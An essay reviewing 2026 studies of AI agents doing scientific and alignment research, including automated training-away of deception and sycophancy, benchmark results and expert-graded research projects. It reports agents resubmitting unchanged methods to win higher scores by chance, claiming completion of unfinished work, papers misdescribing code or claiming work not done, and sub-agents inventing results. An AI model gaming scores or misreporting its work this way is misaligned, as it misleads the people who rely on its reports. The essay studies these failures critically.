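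The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested transfer much more thoroughly. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of the literature and one another's results, wrote up a method before testing it, and trained the model for about half an hour. The agents couldn't train the model to imitate a stronger one, and they never saw the test questions.

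The score was the geometric mean of a method's share of the possible improvement on each of three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved 80%, 80% and 10% would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%, so the agents had to improve results on every benchmark to score well. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held when another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation.

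For comparison, 28 researchers experienced in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the highest scorer of about 150. Some of its lead was therefore luck, for the same reason as in the speedrun example. Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that 150 scored attempts beat a few untested ideas, which would probably also be true if people made the attempts. The agents are much cheaper, though, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a researcher.

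Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and none of these became a reported result. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Predicting protein fitness

All of these tasks are about AI, a subject that might suit language models unusually well. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) tested a team of agents on biology as well as AI. The agents form groups around promising hypotheses, criticize proposals before using computing time on them, and share their failures.

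One task was to predict how changes to a protein affect how well it works. The score is the Spearman correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements, which is 1 if the program ranks the variants in exactly the right order and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance. For binding between the coronavirus's spike protein and the human protein ACE2, the agents' method improved on the best previous model's correlation by 12.5%. Without changes, the method also improved on the previous best by 6.5% across all 217 sets of measurements in the ProteinGym benchmark, which is good evidence that the agents hadn't just exploited a peculiarity of one dataset. On 24 other biomedical tasks, they ranked above about 74% of leaderboard entries on average.

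The result suggests that agents are also good at hill-climbing outside AI research. But biologists had already made the measurements and decided that ranking variants was a useful problem. A more accurate ranking can help a laboratory choose which proteins to make, but it doesn't necessarily explain why one binds better than another.

### Whether improving a metric is research

Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in AI consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Gusev and Bernal Neira likewise think that most scientific progress is incremental. If they are right, agents could do much of the work of research without being good at choosing problems.

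However, incremental work doesn't always have a score. "Seeing what breaks" often means noticing a problem that no metric was tracking. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced proofs and research notes rather than higher scores, so their argument doesn't depend on hill-climbing and gives it little support. Kirgis and colleagues argue that hill-climbing can't get agents to form a set of hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognize that an approach has failed.

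Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how much human choices matter. With the benchmarks already set, agents that started with a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. But when agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. Lyu and colleagues found the same problem when they ran an evolutionary search on only two of a task's three settings. Scores on those two held steady or rose, while performance on the third fell. In both studies, the choice of what to measure largely determined whether higher scores reflected a general improvement.

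At least some of this work is more than engineering. A training method that works on unseen tests and larger models would be a normal finding for a machine-learning paper, and the agents came up with the methods themselves. They formed hypotheses, though only about what would raise a score, and tested them competently.

Still, people had decided which failures were worth fixing and how to recognize a fix. Sometimes they need to do this only once, because thousands of agents can share a good benchmark. Anthropic's argument is therefore fairly strong in fields with many such benchmarks. In other fields, a new question usually needs a new measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents would have nothing to optimize for an alignment failure that nobody can yet measure. Agents that could design good measures would remove much of this limitation, but when METR asked models to design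 an evaluation, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

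## Tests of forming hypotheses, designing studies and interpreting results

In most tests with an automatic score, the agent works toward a measure that people have chosen. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested whether an agent could find a good measure by itself. In the simulation, an electron or its heavier relative, a muon, passes a light detector buried in ice, and the agent has to find out whether the arrival times of the light can be used to tell the two types apart. Claude Opus 4.6 made 20 attempts, five under each of four sets of instructions.

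Physicists already know a good answer. A larger share of a muon's light than of an electron's reaches the detector in the first nanosecond. The muon travels in a straight line and gives off light in a cone, so the detector first receives a sharp burst from the stretch of track whose cone points at it. The electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

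When Eulig gave the agents this measure and the physics behind it, all five computed it correctly. They also noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where the detector catches only about four photons. When he gave them only the question, none found a sound measure based on timing, and three made the same mistake.

| Stage | What the three agents did | Was it sound? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | Guessed that the earliest light would separate the particles | Yes |
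| Design | Measured the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own duration | No, because a single late photon changes the duration |
| Running it | Computed average shares of 92% for electrons and 69% for muons at 10 metres | Yes |
| Interpretation | Concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst | No, muons do |
| Reporting | Limited where the result holds, but gave the wrong reason for it | Partly |

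Suppose 20 photons arrive evenly over 10 nanoseconds. The first quarter of that time contains about five of them. If one more photon arrives at 60 nanoseconds, the first quarter becomes 15 nanoseconds long and contains all 20 earlier photons. At 10 metres, a typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14, so electron events were much more likely to include a few late photons. The agents were mostly measuring the number of photons. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data give 37% for muons and 17% for electrons, the opposite order.

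The code worked and its numbers were correct, so no error message could have exposed the mistake. The agents could have found it by trying a fixed window, or by asking why the difference vanished at 25 metres, where both shares were 51%.

The study made five attempts per condition, so it shows that this failure happens but not how often. Eulig also classified the attempts alone, and his distinction between good and bad measures is less clear-cut than it sounds. Even with about 500 events per particle, the good measure shows no clear difference at 25 metres. He plausibly attributes this to the shortage of photons, but an agent could reasonably have rejected the measure for failing there.

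### Predicting which ideas will work

Scientists can rate a hypothesis before anyone tests it, but a highly rated hypothesis may still fail. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead judged AI models against recent scientific advances. They collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and tested each of six models on those that came after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

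In one advance, from December 2025, two compounds strengthened the painkilling effects of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4, whose knowledge cutoff was August 2025, had to predict whether anyone would show this by December, choose the likely approach from four options, predict the date, and propose a method of its own. It predicted that no one would, chose the wrong approach, and gave November 2029 as the date.

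GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49.1% at predicting whether an advance would happen, about the same as a coin toss, and the other five models scored between 45% and 53%. All six predicted that advances would come later than they did, GPT-5.4 by an average of 9.5 months.

The near-chance result is weaker evidence of poor foresight than it seems. GPT-5.4 did only about one percentage point better on advances from before its cutoff, some of which it had probably read about. The questions may be hard partly because they are very narrow. A careful scientist might say no to almost any specific claim about what will be shown by a given date. The main results compare the models with chance, not with scientists.

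The methods that the models proposed are closer to real hypotheses. An AI judge gave GPT-5.4's proposals 5.04 out of 10 overall, but only 3.3 for resemblance to what the scientists had done. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while resemblance rose from 2.2 to 3.3. Newer models' ideas therefore look much more convincing than older models', but are only slightly closer to the ones that worked. However, a problem can have several solutions, and nobody tried the models' proposals, so some low-scoring ideas might have worked too.

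A model that can pick the best of four approaches would be useful to a scientist who already has four. An agent doing science on its own also has to come up with the approaches.

### Choosing experiments

Eulig gave another five agents a procedure: plan the plots, run the simulations, refine the plots, challenge the conclusions and report. All five then computed some version of the early-light measure, but four tried only windows of five nanoseconds or longer, which were too wide to pick out the burst. Those four found a weak effect and dropped the measure. The result depended on how finely the agents measured, which the general research procedure didn't specify.

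*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test that covers many more kinds of research decision. Its questions are based on scenarios from real projects, such as working out a molecule's structure or finding the gene behind a trait. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, the test has 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios, and GPT-5 averaged 65.8% across the scenarios, compared with 62.7% for the older o3. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in eight scenarios. It scored 85% on planning the synthesis of molecules but 23% on identifying them from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which record how their atoms respond to a magnetic field.

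The Decoder concludes that larger models and longer reasoning are reaching their limits in scientific discovery. A gain of three points between two successive models is weak evidence for that, especially since GPT-4o scored only 48.9% on the same test. All of these models are now old. Leading models from different companies often chose the same wrong answers, and that result may be more lasting. If newer models still do this, asking several of them for a second opinion will catch fewer mistakes than it would if their errors were independent.

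*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave much newer models 26 partly solved problems in six fields. In one problem, the agent starts with puzzling observations of an Antarctic ice shelf and runs simulated experiments to find the law that governs how the ice flows. It then submits an explanation and a program. One score depends on the program's predictions. For the other, two AI judges decide which of the experts' insights, such as why ice deforms differently when squeezed or stretched, follow from the explanation.

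| Who found the explanation | Predictive accuracy | Insights | Problems on which it broke basic scientific constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The agents nearly matched the scientists' predictions, which is impressive given that they had four hours and one graphics processor per problem. On average, none of the seven agents surpassed the scientists at prediction, although Geng and colleagues claim in their abstract that agents do. The agents were much further behind on insights, even though they were told that insights would count. Geng and colleagues think the agents treated discovery as optimization and ran too few experiments that would have reduced their uncertainty.

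The verifiability explanation predicts that the same agent on the same problem will do well on the part that a program can score and badly on the rest, as happened here. But the test probably overstates the gap. The experts took many of the insight questions from what human scientists had already found, so an agent with a different but equally useful explanation would get little credit for it. The constraint failures are harder to dismiss, because a new explanation should still respect the basics of its field, though AI judges decided these too.

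### Whether agents change their minds

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 runs by agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on tasks ranging from routine simulations to identifying unknown chemicals. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes agents in this study ignoring their own experimental results.

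In one run, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra and proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's NMR spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the molecule therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester, but then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

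To find such cases in bulk, Ríos-García and colleagues turned the record of each run into a diagram:

1. A language model labels the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and supports each label with a quotation.
2. It draws links between them, for example from a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed, or from a judgement to the hypothesis it contradicts.
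3. The researchers look for patterns in the links. If no link leads from a piece of evidence to anything later, the agent ignored it. If a judgement contradicts a hypothesis and no update follows, the agent failed to change its mind.

The diagram of the run with the ester shows a contradiction but no update. The agent ignored evidence in 68% of the annotated runs and made a claim it never tested in 53%. It never updated a belief in 71% of the runs, and it revised one because a result had refuted it in only 26%. Given that 26%, N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, put it too strongly in telling Science News that even with clear contrary evidence, AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan".

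The labels seem fairly reliable. On a sample of 25 runs, the model agreed with human annotators at least as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The figures are harder to interpret. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine workflows (82% of runs), where they performed best, and least often in tasks that required hypotheses (60%), so ignoring a result must often be harmless. An agent whose first guess is right also has no reason to update it. Without the same figures for human scientists, it's hard to say how bad 68% is.

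Some evidence should also lower confidence in an answer without changing the answer. A chemist who is 95% sure of a structure puts the odds that she is right at 19 to 1. If she then gets a result that is four times as likely if she is wrong, the odds fall to 19 to 4, or about 83%, so she should keep her answer. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) proposes treating a model's beliefs as probability forecasts, which would reveal such changes in confidence.

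Ríos-García and colleagues found that scaffolds matter little, but they tested only two, both simple loops in which a model uses a tool and reads the result. The finding may not hold for much better scaffolds. In a second, more informative experiment, they started agents partway through a solution that had worked before. One or two good steps were enough to help in routine workflows, but in tasks that required hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, so a bad start wasn't their main problem in those tasks.

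### Reversing the data

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, used a more direct method on newer models. They edited the data files for 18 multiple-choice questions about which genes are active in which cells. In one version they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in another they altered the data to support a different answer. An agent that relies on the data should notice the missing evidence in the first version and choose the newly supported answer in the second.

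In one run, the agent was asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The answer was PECAM1, but the data no longer contained that gene. The agent noticed that it was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". The benchmark gave this answer full marks, even though the agent had reached it by elimination.

The last column of the table counts an answer only if the agent got the original question right, responded when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

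| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Met all three conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |

The models could answer most of the questions without any data, so a high score on the original questions shows very little about how well they interpret data. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, followed the data most often. Zhang and Li warn that this reversal in ranking isn't statistically significant with so few agents, and Haiku did better partly by changing its answer without saying that evidence was missing.

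Keeping a textbook answer when one dataset contradicts it can be reasonable, by the same logic as the chemist's 95%. But a scientist would at least mention the conflict, and in most of the runs that ended with the old answer, the model didn't. The multiple-choice format also forces the model to pick an answer. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence for the original answer, credit for that answer was less than half as high if they also added an option for insufficient data.

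Their best experiment replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten questions. The Claude agents then followed reversed data 93% of the time, up from 58% with the real names, and did about as well as before on the original data. Evidently they could already analyse the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes interfered. This is some of the better evidence for the elicitation explanation, because the codes contain no hints about the answer and any laboratory could use them. But a scientist with a new question often needs to know what a gene does, so hiding names would be a poor general solution.

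Eulig found that an agent could reject someone else's mistaken belief and still defend its own. He falsely told five agents that electrons have the larger share of early light. All five checked the claim and rejected it. One then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and justified it by claiming that muon light has an intrinsic spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

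Eulig suggests checking an agent's explanation by working out what it predicts in a situation the agent didn't use to support it, then running that case. This caught four of the seven faulty explanations in his full set of 28 attempts, which included eight by two Gemini models. The other three came from the agents that used a moving window, and catching them required already knowing the right measure. He designed the check after seeing the failures, so its success rate on new failures is unknown.

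### Carrying out a specified analysis

Running an analysis is the stage of research most like coding, so agents should do best there. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 97 tasks in fields including quantum chemistry, molecular dynamics (simulating how atoms move) and materials science. Each task specifies the goal, the data and the files to deliver. In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. It has to measure the gap in each image, compare treated and untreated cells, and deliver a script, two tables, two plots and a report that all agree.

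The best agents, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, fully completed only 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). Their average scores for partial progress were 87.9 and 86.6 out of 100. The highest completion rate was 60% in quantum chemistry and 38% in molecular dynamics. No agent completed more than 9% of the materials tasks. No agent completed any tasks in electrochemistry or environmental science, even though the highest average score was 94.9.

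The strict standard explains much of this. As with the 20-step projects described earlier, an agent that averages 95 points could complete only about a third of its tasks. A missing label on a plot could count as much as a wrong conclusion. The benchmark also grades fields differently. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also shared first place, assesses some of the requirements. In the three fields where agents completed almost nothing, at least 85% of failed submissions fell short on something this judge had assessed, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry. Some of the difference between fields may therefore come from overly strict judging.

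The agents' own reports were a poor guide to whether they had finished. In Claude Code, 75.5% of the 849 unsuccessful runs ended with a message containing words like "completed", as did 90.1% of the successful ones. By these figures, about one in seven runs that reported completion had fully met the requirements. Some of the messages from unsuccessful runs are integrity failures, meaning they claim work the agent hasn't done. Others may come from agents that did the analysis but overlooked a requirement, and a word search can't distinguish the two.

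GPT-5.6 Sol spent less than eight minutes on a typical task, so a scaffold that made it check its files against the list of requirements might help a lot. For now, the results weaken the idea that agents have mastered execution and lack only judgement. They also show that agents do most of a specified analysis correctly, which is valuable to a scientist who checks the result.

### From stages to projects

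Scores on separate stages of research can be a poor guide to how well a model combines them. Song and colleagues also ran eight small projects in which models proposed hypotheses, tested them and revised them. Models that had done badly on questions about metal compounds still found the best compounds among millions of candidates because they searched well, but in chemical synthesis, models that had answered the questions well proposed routes that didn't work.

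Most of these tests also give the agent things it would have to find for itself in a research project. Su and colleagues supplied the right data and the right goal, and Zhang and Li supplied a list of answers that included the correct one. In all of the tests, someone else had already decided that the question was worth asking.

Mistakes at different stages can also hide one another. Eulig's three agents would all have passed a test of only their code, but they chose a window that measured the wrong thing. This produced a large, clear difference that seemed to support their explanation.

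## Whole research projects graded against scientists' standards

Scientists mostly judge one another's research as a whole, asking whether a finished paper answers its question and whether they believe the answer. Three studies from the second half of 2026 judged AI agents by roughly that standard. In one, scientists rejected both papers that agents had written on the scientists' questions. In another, none of 135 agent-written papers met the conditions scientists had set. But in the third, agents recovered 62.7% of the main findings of three papers that the researchers had withheld from them.

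### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues devised the shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't recall the answer from its training data or find it online, and the graders have spent months on the same question, so fluent writing is unlikely to fool them.

The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One is whether a language model's "persona" has separate traits that people can measure and control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from old data, and users may not find out for months. The task is to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy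 has dropped and stays silent when the data have changed harmlessly. The papers' authors wrote both questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a scaffold that runs models from different companies. It had six days, $3,000 of model credit, rented graphics processors and full web access. It could also delegate work to sub-agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

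People intervened three times:

1. They patched a bug in OpenClaw that kept crashing the sessions. After the patch, each crash still cost the agent some of its working memory, 14 times in the alarm project and five times in the persona project.
2. They extended the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, because the agents had handed in drafts that their own AI reviewer rated as weak rejects.
3. They asked for a more readable rewrite, because the papers were close to incomprehensible.

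None of these interventions corrected the substance of the research, so the agents were autonomous in everything after the choice of question.

The researchers gave the persona paper 2 (reject) and the alarm paper 1 (strong reject) on a six-point scale. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, who reviewed the persona paper, found its experiments "bizarre". The agent had picked five traits by hand, trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, and then measured the traits partly by counting such words. He did find one result significant, namely that a model could pick up the style of a badly behaved model without giving its harmful answers.

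For the alarm paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, knew from experience that those signals don't work, so the experiments had given the right results, but he called the conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer had made nearly the same objection, that the failure of six statistics didn't establish that nothing would work. The paper also offered an alarm that used only the model's outputs, but Nguyen considered it a repeat of published methods.

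### How the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures: poor judgement of what is worth publishing, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, an inability to abandon a failing approach, poor use of time and money, and a tendency to forget instructions.

The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but it stopped after five hours, when a quick test of the first gave some positive results, and ignored the other two. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. Each agent had started with its most ambitious idea and tested it on small or artificial datasets, so weak experiments eliminated the best ideas first. Kirgis and colleagues had seen this in trial runs and tried to prevent it. They told the agents not to start writing for 48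 hours, but allowed a sub-agent to waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

The AI reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they never started over. This may be partly because the reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright, and it mixed the fatal flaws with many minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

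Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Both also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject their papers without review.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and got past every technical obstacle except the OpenClaw bug. When a check on a second model seemed to overturn the alarm paper's main result, the agent investigated and found a statistical error. Before the runs, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. Their median estimate of the chance of an acceptable paper was 30%.

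Some of the same researchers had earlier used a similar set-up, with the older Claude Opus 4.6, to build and release an iPhone app without help. In one of the closest comparisons available between coding and science, the weaker model finished the coding project while the stronger one failed at both research projects. But the comparison covers only one app and two papers, and a publishable NeurIPS paper is a much higher standard than a working app.

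Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether Opus or OpenClaw was at fault. Whenever Sol stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the draft and the harness restarted the work. Sol had the opposite budget problem from Opus. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and left only a few hundred dollars of it for writing the paper. It did find and use a dataset with a real shift, where Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But the experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no new contribution. A simple technical explanation is less likely because a different model in its own company's scaffold failed in much the same way.

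Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. Africa remarked in an aside that the persona paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which the agent had never seen. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclosed this and released the reviews and the logs they could make public. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the overblown negative result. But these limitations don't make "these six signals failed, so all signals fail" a good argument, and the reviewers objected mainly to errors of that kind. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, on a larger set of papers.

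They also point to a related study in the natural sciences, Ahmed and colleagues' *Real science is harder than benchmarks* (2026), whose title is its conclusion. Specialized AI systems wrote full papers, and experts compared each one with a human original. The originals were already public, so contamination is a bigger risk than in a shadow evaluation. The experts also hadn't written the originals themselves.

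### Fifteen problems from national laboratories

A shadow evaluation takes days of an expert's time for each paper. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, made a larger test possible by having scientists write down their standards in advance for an AI judge to apply. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, contributed 15 unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and computational chemistry. Some of the ideas involve beating an existing method. About half have no single number to improve. One of these is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer fails.

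The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, the scientist's idea, and all the conditions for success. It has no time limit and can use the web. It submits a paper, the code behind it and the logs of its experiments, which have to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity.** The numbers in the paper match the logs, the paper describes what the code really did, and nothing in it claims work that the agent didn't do.
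- **Completeness.** The submission includes everything the task asked for, such as a dated plan written before the final tests and a training log for each random seed.
- **Sufficiency.** The work meets the scientist's own bar for a successful follow-up, which can include targets for accuracy, fair comparisons and an explanation of the results.

Each condition consists of many specific questions, and a submission is valid only if it passes every question under all three. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions was valid. Only one was complete, and none was sufficient. The table also shows results under a more lenient standard, which requires passing 90% of the questions under a condition. All figures in the table are out of 15.

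| Agent | Integrity, every question | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### How much the strict grading matters

Suppose a condition has 20 questions and a paper has a 97% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 20 is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. With three such conditions, its chance of passing all 60 questions is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. Under the lenient grading, which requires only 18 of 20, its chance of passing one condition is about 98%. So the zero for valid submissions is compatible with fairly good work.

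The lenient grading has the opposite weakness. The questions don't all matter equally, so a paper could pass 18 of 20 and fail the one about whether the new method beats the old one. Lee and colleagues report each condition separately, so it's unclear how many of Astra's four nearly sufficient papers were also honest and complete.

Some of the failures were clerical. Required files or records were missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, and a scientist might forgive a missing log. But the agents would have done badly under more lenient grading too, because 104 submissions had inadequate analysis or explanation and 83 missed scientific targets.

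Nobody had pursued these ideas before, so there are no human papers on them to grade by the same standard. People's work can also fail a strict standard. When METR asked maintainers to judge code that their own projects had already merged, they accepted only 68% of it. Human scientists would surely do better than the agents on these problems, but they might still score well below 100%.

### Claims that didn't match the records

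Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed at least one integrity question. In 90 of them the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent hadn't done. Some of these failures may be careless mistakes, though a reader still couldn't trust the paper. An agent that changes its code without updating the paper gets the same mark as one that deliberately misdescribes the code. Only two submissions presented typed-in results as if the program had computed them.

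In one case, an honest mistake produced a false claim. Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions in two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included only one of the settings. Fable then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, and based it on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, and Fable relied on that report in its later reviews, although four planned experiments had never started. This was a failure of ordinary software practice as much as of scientific judgement, even though Fable is very good at programming.

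Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found such lenient self-checking in 58. In 34, the agent recognized that it hadn't met a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tried hard to improve a method, acknowledged that it missed its main target and did worse on three new materials, and then wrote the paper anyway. In 21 submissions, the agent replaced the required work with something smaller or easier.

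Sol typically finished in 2.9 hours, which is very little for research that a scientist thought could merit publication. It could have kept going, because the harness relaunched agents up to five times if they judged their work incomplete. More time alone doesn't seem to raise scores, since an agent's longer runs scored no better than its shorter ones. However, the longer runs may have been on harder problems.

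The newest models were far more reliable. Claude Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the individual integrity questions, Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%, and Astra passed 97.8%. None of Astra's papers had numbers that contradicted its records, and only one claimed work that Astra hadn't done. On the questions about completeness and sufficiency, Opus 5 passed 66.8%, Opus 5.5 passed 80.0%, and Astra passed 83.6%. So agents seem to be improving faster at reporting their work accurately than at doing everything a scientist asked for.

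Kirgis and colleagues found Opus 4.8 much more honest than Lee and colleagues did. Kirgis's group saw no sign that it had misrepresented its experiments in the final papers of the persona and alarm projects. In *Into the Unknown*, the same model failed on integrity in all 15 submissions and claimed work it hadn't done in nine. The two studies used different standards and instructions. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception in support of an attractive result, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent was also told to double-check its sub-agents, and it caught five cases in which they had invented or misrepresented results. Such checking might prevent many integrity failures, but two projects are too few to establish that.

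### Astra as judge and contestant

GPT-6 Astra also graded all the submissions, including its own. It judged each one four times, and a question counted as passed only if at least three of the four judgements agreed. An AI judge may prefer work that resembles its own, and the choice of judge can matter a good deal. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), a small study of 15 research proposals, found that Gemini and Claude agreed with each other about three times as strongly as GPT-5.4 agreed with the other reviewers.

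A bias toward itself would have led Astra to pass too many of its own papers, but it found none of them valid. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the overall result, though it makes Astra's lead over the other agents less certain. The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is better evidence that newer models are more honest, because there is no obvious reason for Astra's grading to favor one Claude model over another.

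Lee and colleagues compared Astra's grading with the judgements of the scientists who had set the problems. Each scientist read three anonymous papers, written by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgements about whether a paper had achieved its goal. The scientists also listed 133 weaknesses they would raise as reviewers. The grading questions covered 94% of these, and Astra's verdicts matched the scientists' on 83% of those covered. For criticisms about broader scientific quality and impact, the questions covered 75%, and Astra's verdicts matched on 64% of those covered.

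The agreement about goals is impressive because the scientists approved the questions before seeing any AI-written papers. But none of the papers they read was by Astra, so this comparison can't show whether the judge favours its own papers. The comparison also starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it is a good test of whether the judge misses faults that scientists notice, but not of whether it objects to things they wouldn't mind. Under strict grading, one unfair objection is enough to fail a paper. Claude Opus 5 wrote the first draft of the grading questions, and although the scientists made 112 edits to the materials, they may have kept some requirements they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

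### Rediscovering published findings

A rediscovery test counts how many of a paper's findings an agent reaches without seeing the paper. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) ran this test on three papers selected for talks at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. They split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 claims before the runs, then gave the agents the paper's research question and turned off web access. An agent got credit for a claim only if its final report stated something equivalent and supported it with evidence.

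One of the papers studies a neural network that learned to play a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and examines whether the network plans even though nobody designed it to. The paper claims, among other things, that the network's future moves can be read from its internal state, that it improves its plans step by step, and that changing the internal state changes the plan.

The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community that Du and Chung had built earlier. Six agents, running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, choose their own research directions, run experiments, send one another mail and publish papers in an internal archive. A run lasts 300 rounds, and each agent acts once per round. At the end, another agent combines the findings into a long report.

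| Question | Station | Codex agents | AI Scientist-v2, with three different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a game-playing network form plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simpler underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with memory store information over time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

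In the Codex baseline, one lead agent assigns work to others. AI Scientist-v2 is an open-source system that takes a project through fixed stages to a finished paper. Both had at least as much time as Station to run experiments. The Codex agents produced much less text in total than Station. However, Station had already recovered 61.2% after 100 rounds, when it had produced about as much text as they did, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference.

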